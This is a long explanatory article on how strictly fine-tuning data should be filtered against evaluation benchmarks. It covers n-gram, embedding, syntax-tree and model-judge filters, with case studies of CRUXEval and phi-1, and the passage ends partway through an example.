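# Decontaminating fine-tuning data against evaluation benchmarks: how strict overlap filters should be

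## What an overlap filter compares and what makes it strict

Decontamination is the removal of training examples that match the benchmarks developers will later use to score a language model. A benchmark is a fixed and usually public set of problems with known answers. HumanEval, for example, has 164 short Python programming tasks, and the test part of GSM8K has 1,319 arithmetic word problems. Developers report the share of problems that a model solves, and readers use it to judge how the model would do on similar problems. That inference fails if the test problems were in the training data, because the model can then score well by recalling answers. Contamination is the presence in training data of test items, or of content close enough to them to raise the score on them.

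Language models train in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of data that developers choose for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and the model learns to produce that answer. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, an example may contain only a problem and a way to check solutions. The model tries the problem many times, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more likely. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-training stage that many developers now add between pre-training and fine-tuning, with extra mathematics, code and question-answer pairs.

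Fine-tuning sets are prone to contamination because developers assemble them from websites, older datasets and the output of other models, any of which may contain benchmark problems. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two open models, lists plain copies, paraphrases, translations and augmented versions among the forms these problems take.

Whether a near match counts as contamination depends partly on the definition. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call contamination direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, whatever form the item took. A model also gains an advantage from training on the medical case report behind a test question, or on thousands of problems from the same template, but a private benchmark would not have prevented that. Overlap filters aim at direct contamination, which is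 hard to delimit when problems share a template. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open fine-tuning recipe, counts a maths problem as contamination when only its numbers differ from those of a test problem. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, an audit of sixteen reinforcement-learning datasets, counts the removal of such a problem as a mistake, so a filter's measured accuracy can depend on which definition is used.

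### The unit and the closeness

Every overlap filter rests on two separate choices: what to compare, and how alike two things must be before the training example goes.

An overlap filter for the code benchmark CRUXEval could compare several different units. Each of the benchmark's 800 items consists of a Python function of 3 to 13 lines, one input, and the output that the function returns for it (Gu, Rozière et al., 2024). The model sees the function and has to complete an assertion, such as `assert f(2) == 4`, from which either the input or the output is missing. A filter could look for the input-output pair, the function, or the whole program that contains the function. Weak decontamination removes an example only if both the function and the pair match, while strong decontamination removes every example whose function matches, whatever the pair.

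For word problems, filters usually compare the problem statement. *Tulu 3* compared prompts alone because developers often regenerate the answers in training sets with a language model, and a new answer would make a copied question harder to detect. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for very large text collections, also favors checking questions, because an answer may be a single number or option letter, which is too little to identify the question. For the open model Olmo 3, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports matching the full text of multiple-choice answers instead of the letters A to D. Long answers can be compared on their own. *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025) excludes any training sample that shares a run of 20 words with a test answer.

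Filters differ in how close a match they require. The loosest require an exact string match, usually after cleaning up the text. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on a model that writes formal mathematical proofs, replaces each theorem's name with a placeholder before comparing, so that renamed theorems still match. It automatically confirms a match only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, because short generic statements can match by accident. An exact match can also cover just part of an example. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on code, removes any function that contains a piece of a benchmark prompt or solution.

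N-gram overlap counts the runs of n consecutive words or tokens that occur in both texts, so a filter can act on a partial match. Filters for code can also compare syntax trees. A parser turns each program into a tree of operations, without spacing or comments, and the filter counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. If the filter also ignores names, two programs that differ only in their variable names have identical trees.

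Embedding similarity compares content rather than wording. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and removes examples that score above some threshold. This can catch a paraphrase that shares almost no phrases with the original, but it also catches texts that only share a subject. The *Tulu 3* team tried exact, n-gram and embedding matching, found it hard to tell paraphrase from general similarity with embeddings, and settled on 8-gram matching. There is also no agreed threshold. *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, uses 0.85, while the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) takes candidates between 0.75 and 0.95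 and relies on exact matching for anything closer.

The last option is to have a language model compare the training example with the test item and judge whether they are the same problem. Millions of examples and thousands of test items make far too many pairs to judge this way, so developers first shortlist pairs using methods that take less compute. The *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* pipeline shortlists pairs with two similarity scores, then uses a judge model to make the decision. In the pipeline that Xin audited, the judge sorts pairs into four classes (same problem, one contains the other, variant, different), and the pipeline removes training examples only for "same" and "contains" verdicts.

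### Counting shared n-grams

N-gram filters are the most common kind, and their arithmetic is simple. Write G(t) for the set of n-grams in a test item t, and G(x) for the set in a training example x. The containment of the test item in the training example is then

C(t, x) = |G(t) ∩ G(x)| / |G(t)|

that is, the n-grams the two share, divided by the n-grams of the test item. Take this invented test item: "A train travels 60 miles in 2 hours. How far does it travel in 5 hours?" A training problem has 80 in place of 60 and 3 in place of 5. Each has 16 words, and the longest run they share is ten words, from "miles" to "travel in".

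| n | n-grams in the test item | Shared | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 8 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 13 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

With a threshold of 50%, the filter removes the training problem at n = 3 and keeps it at n = 8. With a threshold of 30%, the 8-gram filter removes it too. At n = 13, no threshold above zero removes it. A larger n and a higher threshold both make a filter looser. The threshold sets how much of the test item has to reappear, while n sets how many consecutive words must match for the overlap to count. Changing every thirteenth word of a text therefore brings its 13-gram containment to zero, and items shorter than n words cannot match.

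A small n, by contrast, can flag text unrelated to the benchmark. *Latxa* (2024), on a language model for Basque, notes that runs of one to five words are often common word combinations, which turn up in any large body of text.

The 13-gram rule comes from GPT-3. Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*) searched their pre-training text for every run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, and deleted the run together with a 200-character window around it. At first they deleted the whole document, but that removed entire books because of a single quoted line. In a companion analysis of the test items, they varied the match length from 8 to 13 words. They set the minimum at 8 because shorter matches were often spurious, and the maximum at 13 for performance reasons. They did not base either bound on a measured effect on scores.

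Later rules vary both numbers, and sometimes the unit of counting. The GPT-4 report counts a shared run of 50 characters as contamination, according to Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. *Infini-gram mini* also uses 50-character strings, but computes containment over them and calls a test item clean below 20% and dirty at 80% or above. One filter Xin audited removes an example at 50% overlap in 13-grams. Google's PaLM report set the threshold at 70% of 8-grams. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, call the PaLM definition strict because it requires so much overlap that it would have removed very few documents. The word "strict" causes some confusion in this literature because a strict definition of contamination makes a loose filter.

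A filter's strictness depends as much on the denominator of the overlap fraction as on n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) drops a document if at least 80% of the document's 13-grams occur in the evaluation set. This removed 0.6% of the documents in the Pile, a large open training collection, and 5.3% of the Pile's GitHub documents. Because the denominator is the number of n-grams in the document, the filter keeps a book that quotes one line of a test, but it also keeps a long file that contains a complete test item.

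### One function and six training examples

A small invented case brings the two choices together. The benchmark item is a three-line function with one input-output pair:

```python
def f(text):
    parts = text.split("-")
    return parts[0].upper()

assert f("ab-cd") == "AB"
```

The function returns whatever stands before the first hyphen, in capitals. Suppose the fine-tuning set holds these six examples:

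- A is an exact copy, assertion included.
- B has the same function with a new input: `assert f("x-y-z") == "X"`.
- C renames the variables and keeps the assertion.
- D keeps the assertion and does the same job with different code.
- E is a file of 4,000 tokens that contains the function word for word, without the assertion.
- F is an unrelated function that happens to use the same library call, `split`.

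```python
# C
def f(s):
    items = s.split("-")
    return items[0].upper()

# D
def f(text):
    head, sep, tail = text.partition("-")
    return head.upper()

# F
def f(text):
    return len(text.split("-"))
```

In the n-gram rows of the table, the filter compares only the code, without the assertions. The embedding and judge rows list expected outcomes, because the actual outcome depends on the model the filter uses.

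| Filter | A copy | B new input | C renamed | D rewritten | E long file | F unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function and input-output pair both identical | removes | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Function occurs word for word | removes | removes | keeps | keeps | removes | keeps |
| 8-gram containment of at least 50% | removes | removes | keeps | keeps | removes | keeps |
| 5-gram containment of at least 25% | removes | removes | removes | keeps | removes | keeps |
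| 5-gram containment of at least 10% | removes | removes | removes | removes | removes | removes |
| At least 80% of the example's own 13-grams in the test item | removes | removes | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Same syntax tree, names ignored, function by function | removes | removes | removes | keeps | removes | keeps |
| Embedding similarity, high threshold, one vector per example | removes | removes | removes | keeps | keeps | keeps |
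| Embedding similarity, low threshold, one vector per example | removes | removes | removes | removes | keeps | removes |
| Judgement by a language model | removes | removes | removes | removes | removes | keeps |

If every name, string, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, the benchmark function has 23 tokens, which form sixteen 8-grams and nineteen 5-grams. Example C renames two variables, so it shares none of the function's 8-grams, but it still shares five of the 5-grams (26%).

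The rewritten function D, which teaches exactly what is being tested, shares 2 of the 19 5-grams (11%), while the harmless function F shares 4 (21%). Any threshold low enough to remove D therefore also removes F.

Example E shows how the choice of unit affects the score. The file contains the whole benchmark function, so the function's containment in the file is 100%. Dividing by the file's 13-grams instead gives a score of about 0.3%, because the function supplies only 11 of the 3,988. An embedding of the whole file has the same weakness, since a single vector represents 4,000 tokens and only 23 of them come from the function. Splitting the file into functions before comparing would fix both problems.

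### Missed duplicates and false removals

A filter can miss a duplicate, which leaves a contaminated example in the training data, or make a false removal, which discards an example that was not contamination. If D counts as contamination and F does not, the 5-gram filter at 25% misses a duplicate and the same filter at 10% makes a false removal. Missed duplicates inflate the score and mislead anyone who relies on it, while false removals hurt the developer, whose model loses useful training material. Tu and colleagues see no theoretically optimal way to reconcile the two errors, and describe current practice as largely empirical.

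Contaminated examples generally have higher similarity scores than clean ones, but the ranges overlap, so a filter that catches more contamination also tends to remove more clean examples. Xin measured this tradeoff on mathematics problems, using human labels for a sample of candidate matches. The filters removed every example that shared enough wording with a benchmark problem, plus every example above a given cosine similarity. On labeled pairs from held-out datasets, the filter with a cosine threshold of 0.80 caught 99% of the contaminated pairs, but only 16% of the pairs it flagged were contaminated. At 0.95, it caught 63%, and 82% of the pairs it flagged were contaminated.

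Changing the threshold improves one figure in this trade-off but worsens the other. The table suggests that a better signal can improve both, since a syntax tree separates C from F and a competent judge separates D from F, while counting 5-grams could do neither. Most signals that rely on shared wording fail on very short test items. *Infini-gram mini* reports that the commonsense question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched unrelated dialogue on the web.

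### Removing test items instead

Researchers can also use the same overlap measures to set aside test items that match the training data, leaving the training data unchanged. Brown and colleagues did both. After filtering the training text, they marked each test item "dirty" if it shared an n-gram with any training document and "clean" otherwise, then scored GPT-3 again on the clean items alone. They did this because a bug had stopped their filter from working on long documents, and training the model again was too expensive. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, so developers can usually filter before training.

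Setting test items aside changes the test while leaving the model as it was. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the filter flagged 94% of the items as dirty because their passages appeared in the training text, though the questions and answers did not. GPT-3 did worse on the remaining clean items, and Brown and colleagues attributed this to those items being somewhat different in kind.

Comparing clean test items with dirty ones can also give false reassurance, because it cannot reveal contamination that the labels missed. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on data to which they had added the test items and answers of a news-summarisation benchmark, and compared it with a model that had not seen them. They then sorted the test items from clean to dirty by the overlap rule of the Llama 2 report. The added items raised the overall quality score from between 0.57 and 0.60 to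 between 0.65 and 0.70, and raised it in every group, including the clean one. The average overlap in each group was identical for the two models, so the labels evidently did not reflect the added copies.

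## CRUXEval: fine-tuning on assertions at three levels of overlap

Gu and colleagues built CRUXEval to test whether a model can work out what a given piece of code does, whereas HumanEval and similar benchmarks test whether it can write a function that fits a description. They also ran fine-tuning experiments on this skill. In one, the training data contained no functions from the benchmark. In another, half of the training examples used benchmark functions with different inputs. A fine-tuned model's score combines gains from practising the task with gains from having seen the test functions, and these experiments partly separate the two.

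The benchmark has two tasks, output prediction and input prediction, in which the model fills in the missing output or input of an assertion. One function strips any letters "a" from the end of a string and then any letters "e". Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string doesn't end in "a" and only the last two letters are removed. GPT-4 wrongly answered "xxxx". To score an answer, the researchers ran the completed assertion and checked that it held. Output prediction therefore has one correct answer per item, while input prediction accepts any input that produces the stated output.

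Before any fine-tuning, Code Llama 34B, an open code model from Meta, scored 46.5% on input prediction and 41.1% on output prediction. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 67.1% and 63.4%. These are pass@1 scores for direct answers. When the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought), GPT-4 reached 74.8% and 81.9%, but Code Llama 34B reached only 50.4% and 46.0%. The choice of which 800 items to include gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

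### A benchmark and a training set from the same generator

Code Llama 34B wrote every function in the benchmark. For each prompt, Gu and colleagues picked one of 69 methods of Python's string, list and dictionary types, such as `str.zfill`, and asked the model for five test inputs and a function that used the method. Each prompt also included two of ten worked examples that the researchers had written by hand. They ran the functions on the inputs to obtain the outputs, which produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 input-output pairs.

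With a fixed pair of worked examples, the generator produced only about 5,000 different functions in about 60,000 generations. Rotating through all 25 combinations of examples reduced the repetition. A generator that often produces exactly the same function probably also produces many that differ only in a name or a constant, and those are harder for an overlap filter to catch.

The researchers built the benchmark only from functions that a good programmer could follow in about a minute without notes. A function had to be between 75 and 300 characters long, use all its arguments, finish within two seconds, and always return the same output for the same input. It could not import libraries or do difficult arithmetic. The researchers drew the final 800 items at random from about 1,700 that met these criteria, after checking that 800 were enough to rank models reliably.

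The fine-tuning data came from the same procedure, with the same generator, prompts and list of methods, but without these quality filters. Some of the training functions were therefore longer or messier than anything in the benchmark. The data had 138,889 samples, each with a function, an input and an output.

The shared generator could also have affected the starting scores, because Code Llama 34B might have an advantage on functions it wrote itself. The researchers tested this on trial sets written by different models. Code Llama 34B scored 29.9% on input prediction for its own functions, compared with 33.8% for functions written by the smaller Code Llama 13B. The models they compared also ranked in the same order whichever model had written the functions. (All these scores are lower than on the benchmark itself because the trial sets used a different prompt and a looser quality filter.)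 So the 46.5% and 41.1% do not seem to owe much to authorship, but this finding does not extend to the effect of training on 138,889 more samples from the generator.

### Three levels of overlap, two experiments

Gu and colleagues' strictest setup, strong decontamination, removed every training sample whose function matched one in the benchmark. The middle setup, weak decontamination, removed a sample only if its input-output pair matched as well. For the loosest, which they call "cheating", they collected 7,259 samples that all used benchmark programs with different input-output pairs. They drew half of the training mixture from this small set and half from the ordinary one.

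The paper describes three levels but has training curves for only two of them, with none for a training set that has only been through the weak filter. Its main text introduces weak decontamination, then describes the half-and-half mixture as the set that the researchers trained on. The appendix presents the same mixture as the cheating setup. A slide from a conference talk by Gu and colleagues gives the decontamination as "50% function level, 50% test level", which is consistent with a mixture where one half contained no benchmark functions and the other half contained only benchmark functions but excluded the exact test pairs.

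That gap matters because the mixture contains far more benchmark functions than a developer would normally get by applying a weak filter to the raw data. The 7,259 samples equal about 5% of the 138,889 but make up half of the mixture, so each came up about 19 times as often during training as a sample from the ordinary set. This heavy weighting makes sense for the researchers' purpose, which was to find the upper limit of what fine-tuning could do.

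The heavy dose may not be an upper limit either. A model that repeatedly sees the same few thousand assertions can memorise them without learning anything about the inputs in the test. Fewer repetitions with more varied inputs might have helped it more. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one extreme mixture, and readers have to guess the effect of ordinary weak decontamination from it.

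| Model and training data | Samples that use benchmark functions | Input prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B, no fine-tuning | none | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, strong decontamination | none with identical code | rises, then levels off | rises, then levels off |
| Fine-tuned, weak decontamination only | perhaps 5% | no result | no result |
| Fine-tuned, "cheating" mixture | 50% | levels off under 70% | levels off under 70% |
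| GPT-4, no fine-tuning by the researchers | unknown | 67.1% | 63.4% |

Under strong decontamination, accuracy on the test items rose on both tasks and then levelled off fairly quickly, while accuracy on a random sample of 500 training items kept climbing. By then the model was memorising its training set without getting better at new functions, and it memorised more easily on output prediction than on input prediction. The paper describes the gain somewhat inconsistently, as modest in an appendix heading and as significant in the text below it.

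Code Llama 34B matched GPT-4 on both tasks after fine-tuning on the cheating mixture, but its test accuracy again levelled off, at just under 70%. If matching GPT-4 means scoring at least as high, the model gained between 21 and 24 points on input prediction and between 22 and 29 points on output prediction. Gu and colleagues think the plateau may mean that execution is too hard to learn from such simple fine-tuning.

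The conference version, which Gu and colleagues published at ICML 2024, has the same experiments and nearly the same text as the preprint. It keeps the training curve for output prediction in the main text but moves the curve for input prediction to an appendix, along with the discussion of limitations, which includes an important admission about exact matching. The statement that the fine-tuned model matched GPT-4 is in the preprint and on the CRUXEval project page, but not in the conference paper's account of fine-tuning. Both versions put the strong-decontamination result in an appendix, so someone who reads only the main text sees only the results from training data that included benchmark functions.

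### Why the gain cannot be split exactly

To find out how much an overlap filter matters here, one would divide the total gain into two parts:

S(mixture) − S(base) = [S(strong) − S(base)] + [S(mixture) − S(strong)]

S(base) is the score before fine-tuning, S(strong) is the score after training on strongly decontaminated data, and S(mixture) is the score after training on the cheating mixture. The first bracket is the gain from practising the task on other functions. The second is the extra gain from practising on the benchmark's own functions. Matching on functions can remove only this second gain.

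The paper has exact figures only for S(base). It shows the fine-tuned results only as curves over roughly 800 training steps. The test sets may also differ, because Gu and colleagues measured the strongly decontaminated model's accuracy on "a superset of CRUXEVAL", meaning the 800 items plus some others. The pool of about 1,700 candidates would be one such superset. The extra items might be somewhat easier or harder than the 800. Even with identical test sets, a difference of a point or two between the curves would be within the noise.

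A superset also makes it less certain that the strong filter left no test functions in the training data. The filter removed functions "used in the benchmark". If that meant only the 800 official items, functions from the additional test items could have stayed in the training set, perhaps with their test pairs. That would inflate S(strong) and make the second bracket look smaller than it is. This problem does not arise if the filter covered the whole superset.

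The inflation caused by function overlap is the difference between S(strong) and S(mixture), which the paper does not report. The distance to 100% does not measure it, so the fact that even a model trained mostly on benchmark functions could not pass 70% does not show that overlap does little harm. The total gain was large enough to change a ranking. Code Llama 34B started more than 20 points behind GPT-4 and ended level with it, and a reader who saw only the final scores would have concluded that the open model had caught up.

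The study also did not test the fine-tuned models on a control benchmark. Gu and colleagues leave open whether training on execution helps a model write code, but they found that gains in writing code do not necessarily improve execution prediction. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama 34B fine-tuned to follow coding instructions, had raised the HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%. On CRUXEval, it scored 42.8% on input prediction and 41.2% on output prediction, no better overall than its base model.

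### Answers that pass the weak filter

Weak decontamination keeps the answers to output prediction out of the training data, in the literal sense that the model never sees the test input together with its output. However, it can let through correct answers to input prediction.

Take the invented function from the previous section, which returns whatever stands before the first hyphen, in capitals. The benchmark pair is "ab-cd" and "AB". Suppose a training sample has the same function with this assertion:

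```python
assert f("ab-x") == "AB"
```

The weak filter keeps the sample because it has the same function as the benchmark item but a different input-output pair. The input-prediction item asks for any input that makes the function return "AB", and "ab-x" is one, so the model can now pass by recalling the training sample. This will happen more often when more inputs lead to the same output. Functions that return True or False are the extreme case, because nearly any training pair with the right truth value contains a valid answer.

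On output prediction, functions with few possible outputs leak more weakly. For example, one CRUXEval function that GPT-4 failed on returns one of two fixed strings. A few training examples of such a function teach a model both strings, and perhaps which is more common, so it can guess correctly much more often than usual without following the code. For a function that rearranges a long string, the other input-output pairs reveal much less about the tested output.

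Gu and colleagues do not report how many of the 7,259 samples had the same output as the test item for their function, so the size of this effect is unknown. A better weak filter for input prediction would remove every sample with the same function and output as a test item, whatever the input. Strong decontamination removes these samples and every other sample that uses the function.

### Near-copies and the common source

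The strong filter can also miss overlap. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that in their first fine-tuning experiment they looked only for exact string matches, so semantic duplicates and programs with small changes may have remained and raised the score. Like the word-for-word filter in the previous section's table, this one would have kept the renamed copy and the rewritten function.

Renaming the variables in a copied program probably does little to reduce what a model learns from it. In a separate test without fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the variable names in part of the benchmark with `x0`, `x1` and so on. Code Llama 34B's score rose from 46.5% to 48.0% on input prediction and fell from 41.1% to 39.1% on output prediction. The researchers offered this as evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the code should do clearly worse on an altered version. The result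 also suggests that the model works mainly from the operations in the code. If so, training on a renamed copy should help it nearly as much as training on the original, but this is an inference, because the researchers did not train on renamed copies.

Strong decontamination was strict in filtering by function, but it removed only close matches and so missed renamed copies. Comparing syntax trees instead would have caught these with little extra work.

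Even if a perfect filter had removed every duplicate, the remaining training data would still have come from the same generator, prompts and method list as the test. It would give a model many thousands of practice questions on the same kinds of string, list and dictionary operations that CRUXEval tests. No overlap filter is meant to remove such data, and most of it does not count as contamination, yet the training raised the score on both tasks.

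Before fine-tuning, Code Llama 34B's score of 41.1% on output prediction gave a rough idea of how well it could follow short programs in general. After fine-tuning, the score measures how well the model handles programs from one particular generator after heavy practice on that generator's programs. The model may do much worse on ordinary code. Strict filtering does not make the two scores comparable, and the developer would also have to disclose the training.

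### The effect of writing the assertion the other way round

Part of the gain came from the format of the assertions, which is even further removed from the test items. Gu and colleagues trained on `assert f(input) == output` for output prediction and on the reverse, `assert output == f(input)`, for input prediction. Both forms put the missing part at the end, which suits a model that writes from left to right. At test time they asked the model to complete assertions in the form it had trained on.

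To see how much the form mattered, they trained one model on each version and tested both models on both tasks. The two assertions mean the same thing in Python, but when the test reversed the form used in training, the model had trouble even with its training examples, and its accuracy on the test items levelled off lower. The difference was almost 10 points on input prediction. Training in the reversed form still gave better results than no fine-tuning.

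The researchers compare this with the "reversal curse", the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" statements often fails to learn "B is A". The result has two consequences for decontamination.

A filter that compares assertions as strings will miss a reversed copy. `assert "AB" == f("ab-cd")` and `assert f("ab-cd") == "AB"` are different strings with the same function, input and output, so the filter has to split each assertion into those parts and compare them. Training on reversed practice data still helped, so training on a reversed copy of a test item probably would too, although the experiment did not measure this directly.

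A jump in a score is also not always due to a leak, since two training sets with the same functions and pairs but different formats produced scores almost 10 points apart on input prediction. An experiment on overlap filters should therefore hold the format constant, so that its effect isn't mistaken for contamination. Gu and colleagues seem to have done so in their strong and cheating setups, since they describe the assertion format as applying to the fine-tuning as a whole.

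### What matching on functions costs

Strong decontamination appears to discard little training data in this case, although the loss of good data is the usual argument against it. If the 7,259 samples in the cheating set are roughly what the strong filter removes and the weak one keeps, the loss is about 5% relative to the 138,889 training samples, or about 1.5% relative to all 489,306 pairs that the generator produced. Gu and colleagues do not say which of these totals the samples came from, so the loss lies somewhere in that range.

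The count is larger than the size of the benchmark would suggest. It comes to about nine training samples for each of the 800 official items, but at 4.8 pairs per function, 800 functions would provide only about 3,000 pairs besides the benchmark's own. Either Code Llama 34B had written many of the benchmark functions more than once, with new inputs each time, or the researchers had collected samples for the whole pool of about 1,700 items, which would provide about 6,500. If the generator repeats functions, matching on functions removes every repetition, so more training samples are lost.

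The paper doesn't test how losing these samples affects the model. That would require training one model on the full set and another on the filtered set, then comparing them on functions that appear in neither. Accuracy on new functions stops improving with most of the training still to come, which suggests that 5% fewer samples of the same kind should hardly matter. The generator can also write replacements.

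Even 5% is high compared with ordinary training data, probably because the training data and the benchmark share a generator. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open language models, describes a scan of all the training data against 208 benchmarks. The scan flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any category, and the rate was highest in the reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the K2-Horizon filter counts whole documents, uses weighted 8-grams and cannot find paraphrased or translated items. But the difference is so large that the CRUXEval figure should not be used as an estimate for data from other sources. It applies when a developer generates training data with the method that produced the benchmark.

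In that case strong decontamination seems worthwhile. It removes a few percent of a data set that can be regenerated, and it prevents the input-prediction leak from exact copies of functions. With human-written data, matching on functions might discard a long file because of one short utility function, since such functions recur in many programs. The experiment provides no evidence on whether this happens.

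### CRUXEval scores in 2026

Scores in the 40s left plenty of room for contamination to raise them. By late 2024, the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) listed 56.5% and 56.0% on the two tasks for an open model using chain of thought. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on execution traces of Python functions, gives 94.3% on output prediction.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, April 2026) reported 99.1% on output prediction for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It did not test input prediction. A model at 99% has almost nothing to gain from contamination, so repeating the 2024 experiment with a current frontier model would make little sense. The experiment would still work with a small model such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct, which scored 40.9% in the 2026 tests, close to Code Llama 34B's starting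 score.

Spiess and colleagues also tested 684 of the benchmark functions on new inputs, making ten for each function by slightly changing the original input. This test bears on the difference between functions and pairs, because a model that had memorised the published pairs should do worse on the new ones. In a further run, they used a longer prompt with instructions to track types and to report an exception if the code would raise one.

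| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Original inputs, longer prompt | New inputs, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano did about as well on the new inputs as on the old ones, so memorised pairs cannot explain their scores. GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points on the new inputs, but this is not clear evidence of contamination, because with the longer prompt it lost even more on the original inputs, where the answers had not changed. Rewriting the code without changing its behaviour, or renaming the variables, also lowered its score to about 76%.

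A model could behave like this because it had memorised the exact text of the benchmark, including the prompt, or because it is sensitive to wording for some other reason. Part of the loss with the longer prompt came from GPT-5.2 wrongly predicting an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed model and that compression made it more robust, which would explain the contrast between the two GPT models without any leak. The results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

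The new-input test can reveal memorised pairs, which weak decontamination is supposed to prevent, but it cannot reveal practice on the benchmark's functions with many different inputs, because a model with that practice would do well on new inputs too. A model fine-tuned on the cheating mixture of 2024 might well pass the test. To detect that kind of overlap, a researcher needs new functions as well as new inputs.

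Predicting program output is still far from a solved task when the programs are longer. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) extended CRUXEval's output task to 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. The strongest setting tested, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases when the input led to a short run and in 77.0% when it led to a longer one. It predicted the values of variables partway through the longer run correctly 65.5% of the time. With reasoning set to the provider's minimum, the same model scored 46.2% on the short runs and 32.9% on the long ones, which again leaves much room for contamination to raise a score.

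## phi-1: removing programs that resemble HumanEval and retraining

In 2023, Microsoft researchers tested four levels of strictness for filtering the fine-tuning data of phi-1, a small code model. At each level, they removed the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retrained the model.

phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, first trained it on about 7 billion tokens. Most of these were Python code and forum posts that a classifier had selected for educational value, and the rest were textbook passages by GPT-3.5. At that point the model solved 29% of HumanEval. The researchers then fine-tuned it on CodeExercises, a set of 879,500 short Python exercises with solutions, again by GPT-3.5. The score rose to 50.6%, above GPT-3.5's own 47% and well above the 33.6% of StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters.

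Gunasekar and colleagues themselves raised the possibility of leakage, and there were good reasons to suspect it. Each exercise has the format of a HumanEval problem, with a function header and a docstring (a description in words at the top of the function) for the model to complete. GPT-3.5 may well have seen HumanEval, which had been public since 2021, and could have reproduced parts of it in the exercises. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that a commercial model returned the benchmark's own solution even when HumanEval prompts were cut until the task was unclear. Repetition also made memorisation easier, since a full fine-tuning run had 6,000 steps of 256 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or at least 17 passes over the 180 million tokens in the set. Outsiders could not determine whether leakage had occurred, because Microsoft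 released the model but withheld some details of how it had generated the data.

### Four matches, all false

Gunasekar and colleagues first ran the standard check, looking for runs of 13 words shared between the docstrings of the HumanEval problems and those of the exercises. Four HumanEval problems had a match, and all four were false positives. In the pair they print, the HumanEval task is to find the largest positive integer in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, while the exercise is to compute the sum of the squares of the integers' frequencies. The two matched because both docstrings contain the same 15-word sentence defining the frequency of an integer.

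Matching code instead of docstrings has a similar problem. *CIDR* (2026), a collection of industrial source code, removed every file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution, which came to 907 of 404,720 files. Of these, 380 matched a generic way of splitting a list in the PHP version of one benchmark task, and the paper judges most of the removals to be near-matches rather than copies. *CIDR* still excludes them on the grounds that losing clean files is better than keeping contaminated ones, and the loss is only 0.22% of the data.

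All four matches from the 13-gram search were false positives, which could mean that phi-1's exercises were clean or that shared wording was the wrong signal. An example in the paper's appendix suggests the second. One HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list, and one of the exercises is to find the two closest holes from their positions on a line. Both solutions sort the list, compare neighbours and keep the pair with the smallest gap, and they differ only in names. The descriptions share no long run of words, so the 13-gram search missed this semantic duplicate. Gunasekar and colleagues concluded that n-grams were too crude to find similar code.

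### Comparing programs by structure

The researchers replaced the n-gram search with two measures that do not depend on phrasing. For the first, they used a small code model to turn each program into a vector, then computed the straight-line distance between vectors. For vectors of length 1, a distance d equals a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2. In their example, two functions that each return the sum and the product of a list are 0.16 apart, which means a cosine similarity of about 0.987. They kept the threshold for this measure fixed in all four runs but did not publish it, and they did not explain exactly how they combined the two measures.

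The second measure was the edit distance between syntax trees. Take three lines of Python:

```python
total = price * quantity
area = width * height      # size of the room
perimeter = width + height
```

A parser turns the first line into an assignment whose right-hand side is a multiplication of two names. With the names themselves left out, the tree looks like this as text:

```
Assign(Name, BinOp(Name, Mult, Name))
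```

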